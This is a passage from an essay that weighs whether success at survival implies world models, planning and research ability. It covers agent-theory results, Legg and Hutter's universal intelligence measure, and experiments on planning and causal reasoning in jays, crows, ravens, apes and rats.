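The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate goals. A squirrel at a fork that wants a nut at the next step should go left if its chances are 90% on the left and 80% on the right, and also if they are 20% and 10%. It needs to know which way is better, but not by how much or how good either is. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no limit on what the probabilities could be. Their proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal. The deeper goals are different because the choice between "at most three nuts in ten digs" and "more than three" depends on how likely each dig is to turn up a nut.

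An agent with only one goal doesn't necessarily need a full model of its world, however far ahead it looks. In a forest where walking north always leads to food eventually, an agent that always walks north is optimal, and its choices carry no information about what lies south. This is a serious problem for applying the theorem to survival, because a survival task has one reward. Silver and colleagues would reply that staying alive involves a wide variety of subgoals. Richens and colleagues similarly suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to get either-or navigation tasks right without repeated attempts, perhaps because a mistake could kill it. They think this might explain many cognitive abilities without appeal to social life or uncertain food supplies.

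It might, but a squirrel gathering food tries to get as many nuts as it can and never has to aim for at most three. Its success at gathering is no evidence that it would do well at the other requests. The suggestion also relies on the risk of death, which the theorem's assumptions leave out.

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random and that see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below 50%. This limit is needed because an agent that flips a coin between the two halves of an either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the world. The error bound is also larger, rising from 0.053 to 0.079 for a probability of 0.5, a depth of 201 and a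 failure rate of 10%. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each a choice between just two chains.

The extension to agents that see only part of the state is odder, because it holds even if every place looks the same to the agent. In such a world, the agent only needs to make its first choice correctly, since moving at random after that is as good a way as any to reach the test goals. The goals also concern the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is therefore least secure for agents like squirrels, which see only part of the forest and starve if they take too long.

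The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a model in the sense that the information is present in its choices. Richens and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The signs of planning that other researchers have found inside trained networks are separate evidence. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract the probabilities from it, although the table never makes a prediction. This is less than a world model as the term has been used so far, which means a model the agent itself can use. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions, and treats these as separate parts.

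### When the world changes

An agent may also have to cope with changes in the world while its goal stays the same. Suppose half the trees in a forest have nuts, and birds gather on 90% of those trees and on 10% of the bare ones. A squirrel that goes where the birds are will find nuts 90% of the time. Then a hawk scatters the birds, and they settle on trees at random. The same rule now works only half the time. A squirrel that knew nuts attract birds would stop relying on birds after the hawk came. But it couldn't have learned this just by watching the forest beforehand, because the same figures would also fit a forest where birds bring the nuts.

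Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making nearly the best decisions, without retraining, after any of a large set of changes to its environment. Each change is local, meaning it alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value, shifting it or adding noise. They prove that in almost all such tasks, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences how well the agent does, including which variables affect which and how strongly. The model is exact if the decisions are perfect. If they fall slightly short of perfect, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

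One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't relearn her job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To keep assessing risk well, she must already know roughly how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

Coping with changes to the environment takes more knowledge than coping with new goals in an unchanged one. Richens and colleagues note that the probabilities in their theorem about new goals generally don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. But the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem are also harder to meet, because the agent must cope with local changes to every variable in the environment. Squirrels have evolved through droughts and poor harvests, which are a small part of those changes, and Richens and Everitt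 expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have only some of the causal knowledge. They also warn that a simple reward may not be enough to teach an agent a causal model, since the agent can't learn one that its experience leaves undetermined, so a reader can accept their theorem and still doubt that reward is enough.

The 2024 theorem has two further restrictions. First, it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. It doesn't cover a squirrel eating a nut, which changes the forest. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction in 2025 for sequences of decisions. Second, the theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, and Yamin and colleagues ask what happens when it isn't told.

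Imagine a fork in a path that looks the same every year. In wet years the food is on the left and in dry years on the right. An agent that does well in both kinds of year must arrive at the fork with something different in its memory, and Yamin and colleagues calculate how different. Suppose that it always reaches the fork, that the correct turn is worth 10 units of food more than the wrong one, and that being some way off reduces the value of this food by a tenth. If the agent averages at most 1 unit less than the best possible, its memories in wet and dry years must differ by at least

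$$1 - 2\times\frac{1}{0.9 \times 10} \approx 0.78$$

on a scale where 0 means that they are indistinguishable and 1 that they never overlap. An observer who saw only the memory, and knew that both kinds of year were equally common, could tell which kind it was about 89% of the time.

That requirement is real but easy to meet. Remembering whether the ground was wet would be enough, and the animal with two habits and a switching rule already has this kind of memory. Yamin and colleagues note that this result doesn't show that the workings of the world can be recovered from memory. To show that, they need a second theorem, which assumes that the memory holds enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a rich set of additional goals. Here too, getting from a useful memory to a world model depends on a variety of goals that foraging may not supply.

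### One forest or all of them

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built variety into the definition of intelligence itself. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent $\pi$ by its average performance over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is limited. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The environments can't all count equally because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, there are infinitely many of them, with no limit on their complexity.

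A small example shows how much success in one world can differ from success in many. A forest has four trees, and each day one of them has food. The food's location follows a four-day cycle, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible forests. An agent can visit one tree a day for 100 days. The first agent is a lookup table with four rows, one for each day of the cycle, that happen to match its forest. The second agent starts with only the cycle's length. For each day of the cycle, it tries the trees in turn until it finds the food, then keeps going back to that tree.

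| | Days with food in the table's home forest | Average over all 256 forests | Worst forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Learner | at least 88 | at least 88 | at least 88 |

The learner misses at most three times for each day of the cycle, or 12 times in all. The table does better in the home forest, but it gets nothing in 81 of the 256 forests because all four of its rows are wrong there. Somebody who had watched both agents only in the home forest would have picked the table, which is the wrong agent to send to any other forest.

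A much longer table, with a row for every possible history of finding and missing food, could reproduce the learner's behaviour exactly, so the problem with this table is what its rows leave out. The learner is not very general either, because its method would fail in a forest with a five-day cycle. Legg and Hutter's measure includes every computable world, including that forest, so an agent can't score close to the maximum by having the right assumption for one family of forests.

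Nobody can use the measure to settle whether squirrels are generally intelligent. *K* is not computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) adds that it gives very high weight to the simplest problems. The length of a program also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice as highly nontrivial. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recalls his proof that one can tailor the reference machine to any environment. On a machine where the table's home forest had a very short program and every other world a very long one, the table would outscore the learner. Still, the measure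 illustrates the logical point well, because a squirrel's survival is evidence about a few terms of an infinite sum.

### From a model to research

The theorems are more relevant to planning than to research. An agent that has an accurate model of a world and some way of planning with it can plan for any goal defined in terms of that world's states. This is a limited version of the transfer premise, and it doesn't cover goals that require new terms.

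The theorems take the list of states and actions as given, but research can require adding to it. Suppose a forester wants to know why acorns rot, and the states in her model record only how deep each acorn is and whether it has rotted. A perfect model of this kind gives the exact chance of rot at every depth, but if a fungus causes the rot, the model doesn't include it. She has to think of the fungus herself, and she may need a microscope to see it, which would give her new observations and new actions.

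This also holds for Richens and Everitt's theorem, even though the causal model it recovers can include variables that the agent never observes. The agent in their theorem must cope with changes to those variables and receives a description of each change, so somebody has already identified the fungus. Richens and Everitt also say that their framework doesn't naturally represent changes to the set of variables itself.

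A defender could correctly answer that a description of the forest detailed down to the last cell already includes the fungus, so an agent that could reach every deep goal in that world would have to encode how fungi behave. But such an agent would already have to be good at goals involving fungi. The argument assumes most of the ability it was supposed to prove, and gathering nuts gives no reason to assume it.

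An agent can also have a model without being able to discover one. The theorems apply whether the agent worked out its model, inherited it or received it from a designer. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment got theirs from random movement, without forming a hypothesis or choosing an informative test. Research includes deciding what to test next when nobody has supplied the possible answers, and none of these theorems requires an agent to do that.

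The theorems therefore support a version of the near-optimal reading of "implies", in which the agent is competent at many goals, or in many altered worlds, rather than earning near-maximal reward from one task. That competence implies that the agent has information about the world, but doesn't directly imply that it can plan or do research. The theorems don't support the universal reading, because an ordinary survivor doesn't have to meet their conditions, and they don't show how often survivors happen to do so. They give some support to the small-change reading for planning, since an agent that already had an accurate model might need only a procedure for searching through it. To do research, the agent would need, among other things, a way of coming up with the fungus.

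## Do animals plan, or only behave as if they did?

An animal with an accurate model of its world could plan by searching that model. It is hard to tell from behaviour in the wild whether any animal does this, because an animal can prepare for the future without thinking about it. Birds fly to warmer places and bears hibernate before their food runs out, but according to *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008), they are most likely reacting to present signs that the season is about to change. Food hoarding is just as ambiguous, because scrub-jays also hide stones when they have no suitable food, and the stones do them no obvious good later.

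Learned habits can also look like planning. William James gave the example of a man who goes up to his bedroom to change for dinner and ends up in bed in his nightgown. Everything he does fits a sensible plan for going to sleep, but he has no such plan.

### Needs that the animal does not yet feel

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for a need they do not currently feel. On this view, anything other animals do for the future is either an inherited routine or a response to their present state. An ape might fetch a tool to get food when it is hungry, but it would not save one for the next day's hunger when it had just eaten.

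A fair test of planning has to rule out several simpler explanations for the right behaviour. The animal must not already have the need it is supposed to be planning for, or it may just be responding to its current hunger. The right choice must differ from what its species would do anyway. The experimenter must not have rewarded the same choice before, since the animal could then be repeating what worked. The correct option must also not have become attractive in itself, as a lead does to a dog that associates it with walks.

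A team led by Caroline Raby at the University of Cambridge came close to meeting these conditions in 2007. According to Yong, they kept eight western scrub-jays in cages with a room at each end. The birds went without food overnight and spent two hours in one of the end rooms. One room always had breakfast in it and the other never did. After three mornings in each room, the birds received whole pine nuts one evening, with trays of sand in both rooms to hide them in. They hid three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

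The birds could eat their fill that evening, as Science News' *Bird Plans* reports, so hunger is unlikely to explain the hoarding. They had never been able to hide food in these rooms before, so they couldn't have learned that one was a better hiding place. But they might have stored food in the bare room because they associated that room with hunger. Raby's team therefore ran a second experiment with breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the jays could hide both foods, they put more of each in the room that had lacked it.

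A simple rule would produce both results. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's suggestion that jays tend to hide a food wherever they have found less of it. This would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves that raid only one kind of food. Wild American crows do something similar with walnuts. Observers never saw them hide nuts near the trees the nuts came from, and the crows carried some as far as two kilometres. If jays have inherited such a rule, Raby's birds could have followed it without planning for breakfast.

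Another 2007 experiment, by Correia and colleagues, separated present from future appetite. It used specific satiety, the tendency of an animal that has just eaten a lot of one food to lose interest in that food but not in others. If a jay is full of peanuts now but will be full of something else when it returns to its stores, a jay that plans would hide peanuts even though it does not want any now. The scrub-jays hid more of the food they would otherwise lack later, even when they had little desire for it. Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires to anticipate two distinct future needs*, reported that a related species could prepare for two different future appetites.

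These experiments test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly than Raby's, but unlike hers, they do not rule out that the birds learned from earlier rounds. The birds hid and recovered food several times. At the first recovery, they could have remembered what they had hidden and where, learned which choice had turned out well, and repeated it later. Amodio and colleagues point out that this explanation cannot account for Raby's results, and that the rule about spreading food cannot account for all the others, but that together they explain every published experiment of this kind. Two explanations are less economical than one, though both are plausible for birds that live by hiding food.

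Amodio and colleagues then designed an experiment in which a Eurasian jay that planned would hide a different food in a given room than one that spread each food evenly across rooms. Each bird visited three rooms in rotation over nine mornings and found peanuts and macadamia nuts on alternate mornings. A bird that began with peanuts in room A would find peanuts there twice and macadamias once, so it would hide macadamias there if it was spreading its food evenly. But if the pattern continued, it would get macadamias for breakfast in room A on the tenth morning, so a planner would hide peanuts there.

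The six birds that completed the test neither planned nor spread out their food. The researchers compared 13 statistical models, and the one in which each bird had favourite foods but no preference among rooms received a probability of 0.997. The best planning model received 0.0014 and the best food-spreading model 0.00001. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because the birds hid only 62 nuts in all. One bird hid 28 of them, another hid one, and a third hid none. To plan, a bird would also have had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one, which is hard for a jay. A second, simpler experiment gave each bird one food on some mornings and an empty bowl on others, and it also supported neither explanation.

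So the later experiments are equally weak evidence against planning and for the rule proposed in its place. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a review of research on the crow family, adds that Raby's result did not replicate in Canada jays. The main evidence that an animal can prepare for a future need without having practised the preparation therefore comes from eight scrub-jays.

### Tools for later

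Psychologists use a different test, called the spoon test, for apes and for birds outside the hoarding season. The animal must collect a tool in one situation for use in another. The name comes from a folktale about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon, so she takes a spoon to bed the next night.

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported an early version in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). According to Scientific American, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from one useful tool and three useless objects before it had to leave for a waiting room. An hour later the ape could return, and it could get the fruit if it had brought the right tool. Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that both the bonobos and the orangutans solved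 the task. They saved suitable tools more often than the baseline rate. An ape choosing at random would have taken the right tool about one time in four, and would still have had to bring it back. The apes also saved tools overnight, for 14 hours, and another experiment showed that they did not need to see the apparatus when they chose.

Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar task in 2017. The ravens learned to get food by dropping a stone into a box, and also by handing a bottle cap to a human. They then had to choose the stone or cap from among useless objects, 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some trials the choices included a small piece of dog kibble, which the ravens could eat at once, but they mostly chose the stone or cap, which would bring better food later. Neither skill resembles hiding food, so an inherited hoarding routine can't explain the results.

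These experiments are not strong tests of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, however, because the animals may have wanted the food when they made their choice. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf also argued in 2017 that the ravens might not have been planning at all, but choosing an object that had brought them food before. A raven that took a bottle cap for this reason would pass the test without thinking about what it would do with the cap.

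Young children can pass a spoon test by choosing the only object they have reason to value. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, although they remembered the problem they had seen. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence of foresight when a child has only one valued object to choose, and the same must be true of ravens.

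### How a bottle cap becomes valuable

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, worked out whether acquired value alone could produce the results of the ape and raven experiments. He used a learning model with two kinds of memory. One stores *v*, the value of doing something in a particular situation, and the other stores *w*, the value of the situation itself. When an animal in situation *S* does *B* and finds itself in situation *S′*, both memories move towards what *S′* is worth:

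$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_{S} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_{S})$$

Here *u* is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. Under the second equation, whatever regularly comes before a reward gains value too. Trainers rely on this when they teach a rabbit with a clicker. The rabbit has often heard a click just before getting food, so the click becomes rewarding, and the rabbit learns to do things that produce only a click. The temporal-difference learning that Sutton described for chess uses the same idea.

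In the raven's case, the bird sees a cap, takes it, sees the human, hands over the cap and eats. Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and every action a starting value of 1. Suppose that the sight of the human starts at 0, and leave out the small cost that Lind attached to each action. Training then works as follows:

1. On the first trial, the raven hands over the cap and gets food worth 6. The value of handing it over rises by a fifth of the difference, from 1 to 2. The value of seeing the human rises from 0 to 1.2.
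2. Taking the cap led only to the sight of the human, which was still worth nothing at that point. The value of taking it falls from 1 to 0.8.
3. On the second trial, taking the cap leads to a sight worth 1.2, so the value of taking it rises to 0.88. With each further trial, more of the food's value passes to the human and from there to the cap.
4. The raven also handles the useless objects and gets nothing. After five such experiences (Lind's assumption, since he lacked the exact number), the value of taking one has fallen from 1 to 0.33.

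In the test, the raven chooses among the cap and three useless objects. The model gives a higher probability to the more valuable action, but leaves some room for exploration:

$$P(\text{cap}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{cap}}}}{e^{v_{\text{cap}}} + 3e^{v_{\text{useless}}}}$$

| Rewarded training trials | Value of seeing the human | Value of taking the cap | Chance of choosing the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
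| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 | 43% |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 | 85% |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 99% |

The ravens had at least 8 training trials with the stone and 35 with the cap, so the model predicts that they would do well from the start, especially with the cap. It also explains why they passed up the kibble: Lind gave the kibble a value of 2, far below the nearly 6 that the cap had acquired. Food never immediately follows taking the cap, so without the second equation that action would never gain value, and the simulated raven would increasingly choose the kibble.

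This raven stores the cap's value in long-term memory, so a 17-hour wait makes little difference. Lind compares the task to teaching a dog to put its toys in a basket for a reward, which the dog doesn't forget overnight. The long delays in these experiments therefore show how well apes and ravens remember what is valuable, but may not show how far ahead they think. Apes and ravens are also not unusual in giving up a small reward for a better one, since shore crabs reject poor prey when good prey is abundant.

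Lind ran the model on 500 simulated animals, with the same learning settings for ravens and apes. Like the real ravens, the simulated ones did well, got somewhat worse when kibble was available, and became almost perfect when they could use the object at once. They also did better than the simulated apes, which had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. But real ravens chose the stone more reliably than the model predicted. Lind suggests that they benefited from their long experience with people and objects, which the model left out.

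The last experiment with the apes is harder for him to explain. Mulcahy and Call included it to test whether the apes had merely learned that carrying a hook leads to food. Apes that returned with the hook got food without having to use it, so an association between carrying and food should have been enough to make them bring it. Two of the four apes never did, and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call took this as evidence that the apes in the earlier experiments had carried tools because they expected to use them.

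Lind answers that the long gap between picking up the hook and getting food made the connection hard to learn. He could improve the model's fit by increasing the penalty for carrying the hook, but he would be adjusting the model after seeing the result. This result matches his simulations least well, and it comes from the only experiment designed to rule out his kind of explanation. The experiment tested too few apes to settle the matter.

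Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". In their reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inherited tendency to do so. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, although it can't imagine alternative outcomes or rearrange what it knows. If planning means working out consequences, the model doesn't plan. A definition based on behaviour alone can't distinguish an animal that works out consequences from one that doesn't, so Lind's simulations leave it open whether the ravens planned.

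Associative learning can do more than people often expect. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, which Lind co-wrote, argues that three simple equations can optimise whole sequences of behaviour and that evolution can tune the learning to suit each species' way of life. Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, describes a 1964 study in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even when the people were partly hidden.

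But Lind also cites programs that beat human masters at chess and Go, which are poor examples. AlphaZero learned from reward but also searched through possible moves, so its success is no evidence that associative learning could do as well without planning.

### A choice between several useful tools

Boeckle and colleagues set out to design a test that New Caledonian crows could not pass through a general preference for one tool. Two members of the team, Taylor and Suddendorf, had criticized the raven experiment. The crows learned to use a stick to get meat from a tube, a stone to release food from a platform and a hook to operate a food dispenser. All three tools were therefore valuable, but only one would be useful on any given occasion.

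In each trial, a crow had one minute to look at an apparatus with food in it, then moved to a compartment from which it couldn't see the apparatus. Five minutes later it chose one of five items: the three tools, a ball and a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and the crow could take its tool to the apparatus.

The crows learned this timetable with only the tube and the stick. When the tube held meat, they had to take the stick. When it held apple and the tray of objects included meat, they had to take the meat, because the stick would get them only apple. The test used the platform and the dispenser, which the crows knew how to operate but had never used in the timetable. If they chose the object that had brought the most food during training, they would take the stick and always be wrong.

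Nine crows started the training and four reached the test, which had ten trials. A bird choosing at random among the five objects would be right twice on average. The four crows scored 9, 7, 7 and 3. Boeckle and colleagues noticed that the crows never picked the ball or the apple, so there may have been only three options, but three of the crows still did better than chance among three. Their scores also didn't improve during the test, which counts against the idea that they learned the answer from the test's rewards.

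This is considerably better evidence of planning than the raven experiment, though it comes from only three successful birds. It also bears on the transfer premise, because nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools. If the birds were planning, they could do it with a skill their ancestors had not needed.

Boeckle and colleagues admit that they cannot completely rule out associative learning. The crows had already learned that the stone goes with the platform and the hook with the dispenser. Seeing the platform might have brought the stone to mind, and a crow that still had the stone in mind five minutes later could have picked it without expecting to visit the platform again.

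To test this possibility, the researchers suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that plans should then take the apple, because no tool would be useful, but a crow that has merely linked each tool with its apparatus should still take the tool.

Planning several steps ahead is different from planning for a later time. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows problems in which they had to use one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on birds, describes the crows as planning up to three steps ahead. They took the first tool to the right place, used it to get a second tool and used that to get food. A chain of learned values can also produce a sequence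 of actions, so the stronger evidence for planning is that the crows had to choose the right intermediate goal when they couldn't see it.

Other animals have done less well or faced easier tests. Chimpanzees in one experiment did not save the right tokens to exchange an hour later. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that six of eight Goffin's cockatoos kept hold of a stick while using it to get five rewards one after another. The review treats this as a rudimentary form of planning for the near future, because the next reward was right in front of the bird.

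### Routes in the brain

Researchers can also record from rodents' brains and look for a representation of the future before the animal acts. Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, fire when the animal is in particular places. They can also fire in sequences that correspond to whole routes. When such a sequence repeats a route the animal has taken before, neuroscientists call it replay.

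Boeckle and colleagues cite several of these studies when discussing whether animals plan. Pfeiffer and Foster reported in 2013 that the sequences can depict future paths to goals the animal remembers. Such a sequence is closer to what planning requires than the value of a bottle cap, since a value doesn't specify a route. But a brain could represent a route without comparing it with alternatives. To show planning, researchers would also need evidence that the sequence affects which way the animal goes.

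It is less clear whether rodents can put together a route they have never taken. In 2015, Silva and colleagues concluded that hippocampal sequences require previous experience, while Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reported sequences that ran through unexplored space towards a reward. If the second finding is right, the hippocampus does more than replay old journeys, which would make it more useful for planning. But a route to food is a short plan for one kind of goal, and none of this shows that a rodent can prepare for a need it doesn't yet feel.

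### How far ahead, and for what?

The longest delays come from the experiments in which memory for value is the hardest explanation to exclude.

| Animals | Longest wait between choice and benefit | Simpler explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| Western scrub-jays (Raby's experiment) | Overnight | A tendency to spread each food around |
| Bonobos and orangutans | 14 hours | The acquired value of the tool |
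| Ravens | 17 hours | The acquired value of the stone or cap |
| New Caledonian crows | 10 minutes | A remembered link between each apparatus and its tool |

The scrub-jay experiment, if accepted, shows an animal planning for the following morning. Under a stricter test, in which several options are equally familiar and valuable, the best evidence covers about ten minutes. The tool problems suggest that crows can plan about three steps ahead. The primatologist Carel van Schaik told Science News that wild orangutans often call to let others know which way they will travel a couple of hours later. This might show planning over hours, but the calls do not show how the orangutan chose its direction.

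These experiments varied the delay much more than the goal. In all of them the animal was trying to get food, whether by hiding nuts, carrying a hook or exchanging a bottle cap. None shows an animal working towards several unrelated goals over days or weeks, as a person does when saving money, repairing a roof and training for a new job.

The demand premise is therefore not secure for planning. An inherited rule for hiding food or a learned liking for a useful object may be enough for an animal to prepare for the future, much as a rule for switching habits could replace planning in the invented forest. This doesn't refute the universal reading, because nobody has shown that a successful animal cannot plan at all. A jay that stores food sensibly in one experiment and haphazardly in another might be able to plan but not have done so.

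The crows give some support to the tendency reading. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago, so Boeckle and colleagues infer that the two lineages evolved planning separately. If they are right about the crows, selection for survival has produced some ability to plan more than once. How often this has happened is unknown, because researchers have mostly tested apes and members of the crow family, animals they already had reason to think were clever.

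## Do animals do anything like research?

Planning uses what an animal already knows, while research adds to it. A crow might plan well with a stone and still be unable to find out what an unfamiliar object does. Nobody has a test for research as a whole, but psychologists have tested animals for several of its parts. The forester had to come up with the question of why her acorns rotted herself, and look into it even though doing so would bring her no benefit that day. She had to plant acorns at different depths to see what effect depth had, and to think of a cause she couldn't see, a fungus. If her measuring rod was faulty, she had to stop trusting the results from it.

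Research needs all of these together, so an animal that clearly lacks one can't do research in the full sense. An animal may also have one and still be far from being able to do research.

### Exploring before there is anything to gain

Rats learn facts about their surroundings before those facts are useful. *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes an experiment in which rats heard a tone followed by a light 24 times over four days, without any food. Over the next two days, the light came just before a sugar solution. When the researchers later played the tone alone, these rats checked the feeder more than rats that had received the tone and the light separately, and they did so at about the time the sugar would have come. They had evidently learned that the light followed the tone before the light was linked to food. However,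 they learned this passively, not by exploring.

*Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) cites a study in which great apes double-checked the location of food if the stakes were high or checking was easy. An animal interested only in food should do this. Suppose an ape is 80% sure which of two boxes holds a treat worth 10 units of effort. Choosing at once is worth 8 units on average and choosing after a look is worth 10, so looking is worthwhile if it takes less than 2 units of effort. For a treat worth 50, looking is worthwhile if it takes less than 10. The ape benefits from the information a few seconds later, whereas the forester has to wait until spring.

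Exploration with no reward seems to fade quickly, at least in one experiment with New Caledonian crows. In *Of babies and birds* (2014), Taylor, Cheke and colleagues repeatedly left a plastic block in front of a puzzle box with meat inside. In the first ten trials, all five crows touched the block, and three picked it up and dropped it. In the last ten of a hundred trials, no crow touched it, even though dropping it through the right hole would have released the meat.

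### Seeing and doing

One event can predict another without causing it. Suppose that a light comes on in a rat's cage in a fifth of all minutes and always brings both a tone and food, which never come otherwise. A rat that hears the tone can be certain of food. If the rat sounds the tone itself by pressing a lever, the chance of food is still only a fifth. In the notation of causal inference,

$$P(\text{food} \mid \text{tone}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{food} \mid \text{do(tone)}) = 0.2$$

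where "do" marks an event that the agent has brought about. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, compare this to ringing one's own doorbell, after which the chime is no longer evidence of a visitor. Experimenters rely on the same distinction when they change something themselves instead of waiting for it to change.

Blaisdell's team tested whether rats distinguish between causing an event and merely observing it. For six days, 32 rats had three kinds of trial, each four times a day: a light (a click for some rats) followed by a tone, the same light followed by sugar, and a noise together with sugar. The team then added a lever to each cage. For some rats, pressing the lever produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next cage that heard the tone at the same moments, whatever the partner did. If rats understand causes, those that only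 heard the tone should infer that the light had occurred and look for sugar, while those that produced the tone themselves should not.

The researchers excluded five rats that had not learned the task and lost the data of four more through equipment failure. The remaining 23 checked the feeder less when they had made the tone themselves than when they had only heard it. Whether they had made the noise themselves made no difference. This fits the theory, because the noise had been paired directly with sugar and should predict it either way. However, the statistical evidence for this difference between the tone and the noise was borderline (P = 0.05). *Causal reasoning in rats* (2006), which reported these experiments, concluded that existing theories of association could not explain the results.

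A second experiment, with 40 rats, compared the same arrangement with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before sugar. A rat that causes the first event in a chain should still expect the last, so making the tone should not reduce its visits to the feeder. But while the tone was playing, rats that had made it checked the feeder less after both kinds of training. The predicted difference between the two kinds of training appeared only 10 to 20 seconds after the tone ended. There was a reason to look at that period, since sugar was due then after chain training, but by the researchers' own account the rats given the other training should have expected sugar during the tone.

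Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated both experiments and offered a simpler explanation, that a rat busy with the lever is less likely to go to the feeder. They found that rats approached the feeder less when they pressed the lever more. Blaisdell and his co-authors had already argued against this explanation, because rats pressed about equally often whether or not it produced the tone (21 times against 19 on average), and rats that made the noise got to the feeder without trouble. They couldn't compare lever presses in the second experiment because a programming error had lost the data.

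Bowers and Timberlake reproduced the main effect with 20 rats and then argued against both explanations. They recorded the rats' behavior every tenth of a second, including before the tone. Rats about to press the lever had just been nosing the feeder more than their partners. After pressing, they spent at least as much time at the far wall as their partners did, so the lever was probably not keeping them from the feeder, which was only four inches away. They also didn't seem to have lost interest in food generally. Bowers and Timberlake think that a hungry rat noses around for food, seizes the lever much as it would seize a cricket, and is then less inclined to nose for a few seconds, which happens to be when the tone starts. Their best evidence is that rats whose lever produced no tone showed the same rise and fall in nosing around each press.

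They did not repeat the noise or chain conditions, where a causal reasoner should behave differently. But they point out that Dwyer's team had found the same reduction in those conditions, which is hard to explain by causal reasoning. The training is also a problem. The tone and the sugar each followed the light but never came on the same trial, so a rat that tracked which events occurred together might have concluded that the tone ruled out sugar. Three teams have found the effect, so it looks solid, but the claim that it comes from reasoning about causes now looks doubtful.

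Rats can combine what they know about their own actions with what they learn later. *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats* describes rats that could produce a harmless sound and then learned that the sound came before an unpleasant event. They avoided producing the sound unless the unpleasant event had lost its force. The paper suggests that this kind of causal reasoning may be built from associations. Someone who accepts that could say that the rats reason causally and that associative learning explains how.

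Even so, none of these rats pressed a lever to find something out. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions*, tested for a more modest ability. They asked whether rats learn differently about a signal because they produced it themselves, and found no such effect in the standard measures of goal-directed behaviour.

### Using a cause that one has only watched

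Taylor and colleagues used a puzzle box to test for something closer to an experiment. They define a *causal intervention* as working out by observation alone that one thing causes another, then inventing an action to produce the cause. They call this ability the cornerstone of the scientific method, because it lets an agent tell two possible causes apart by producing each in turn.

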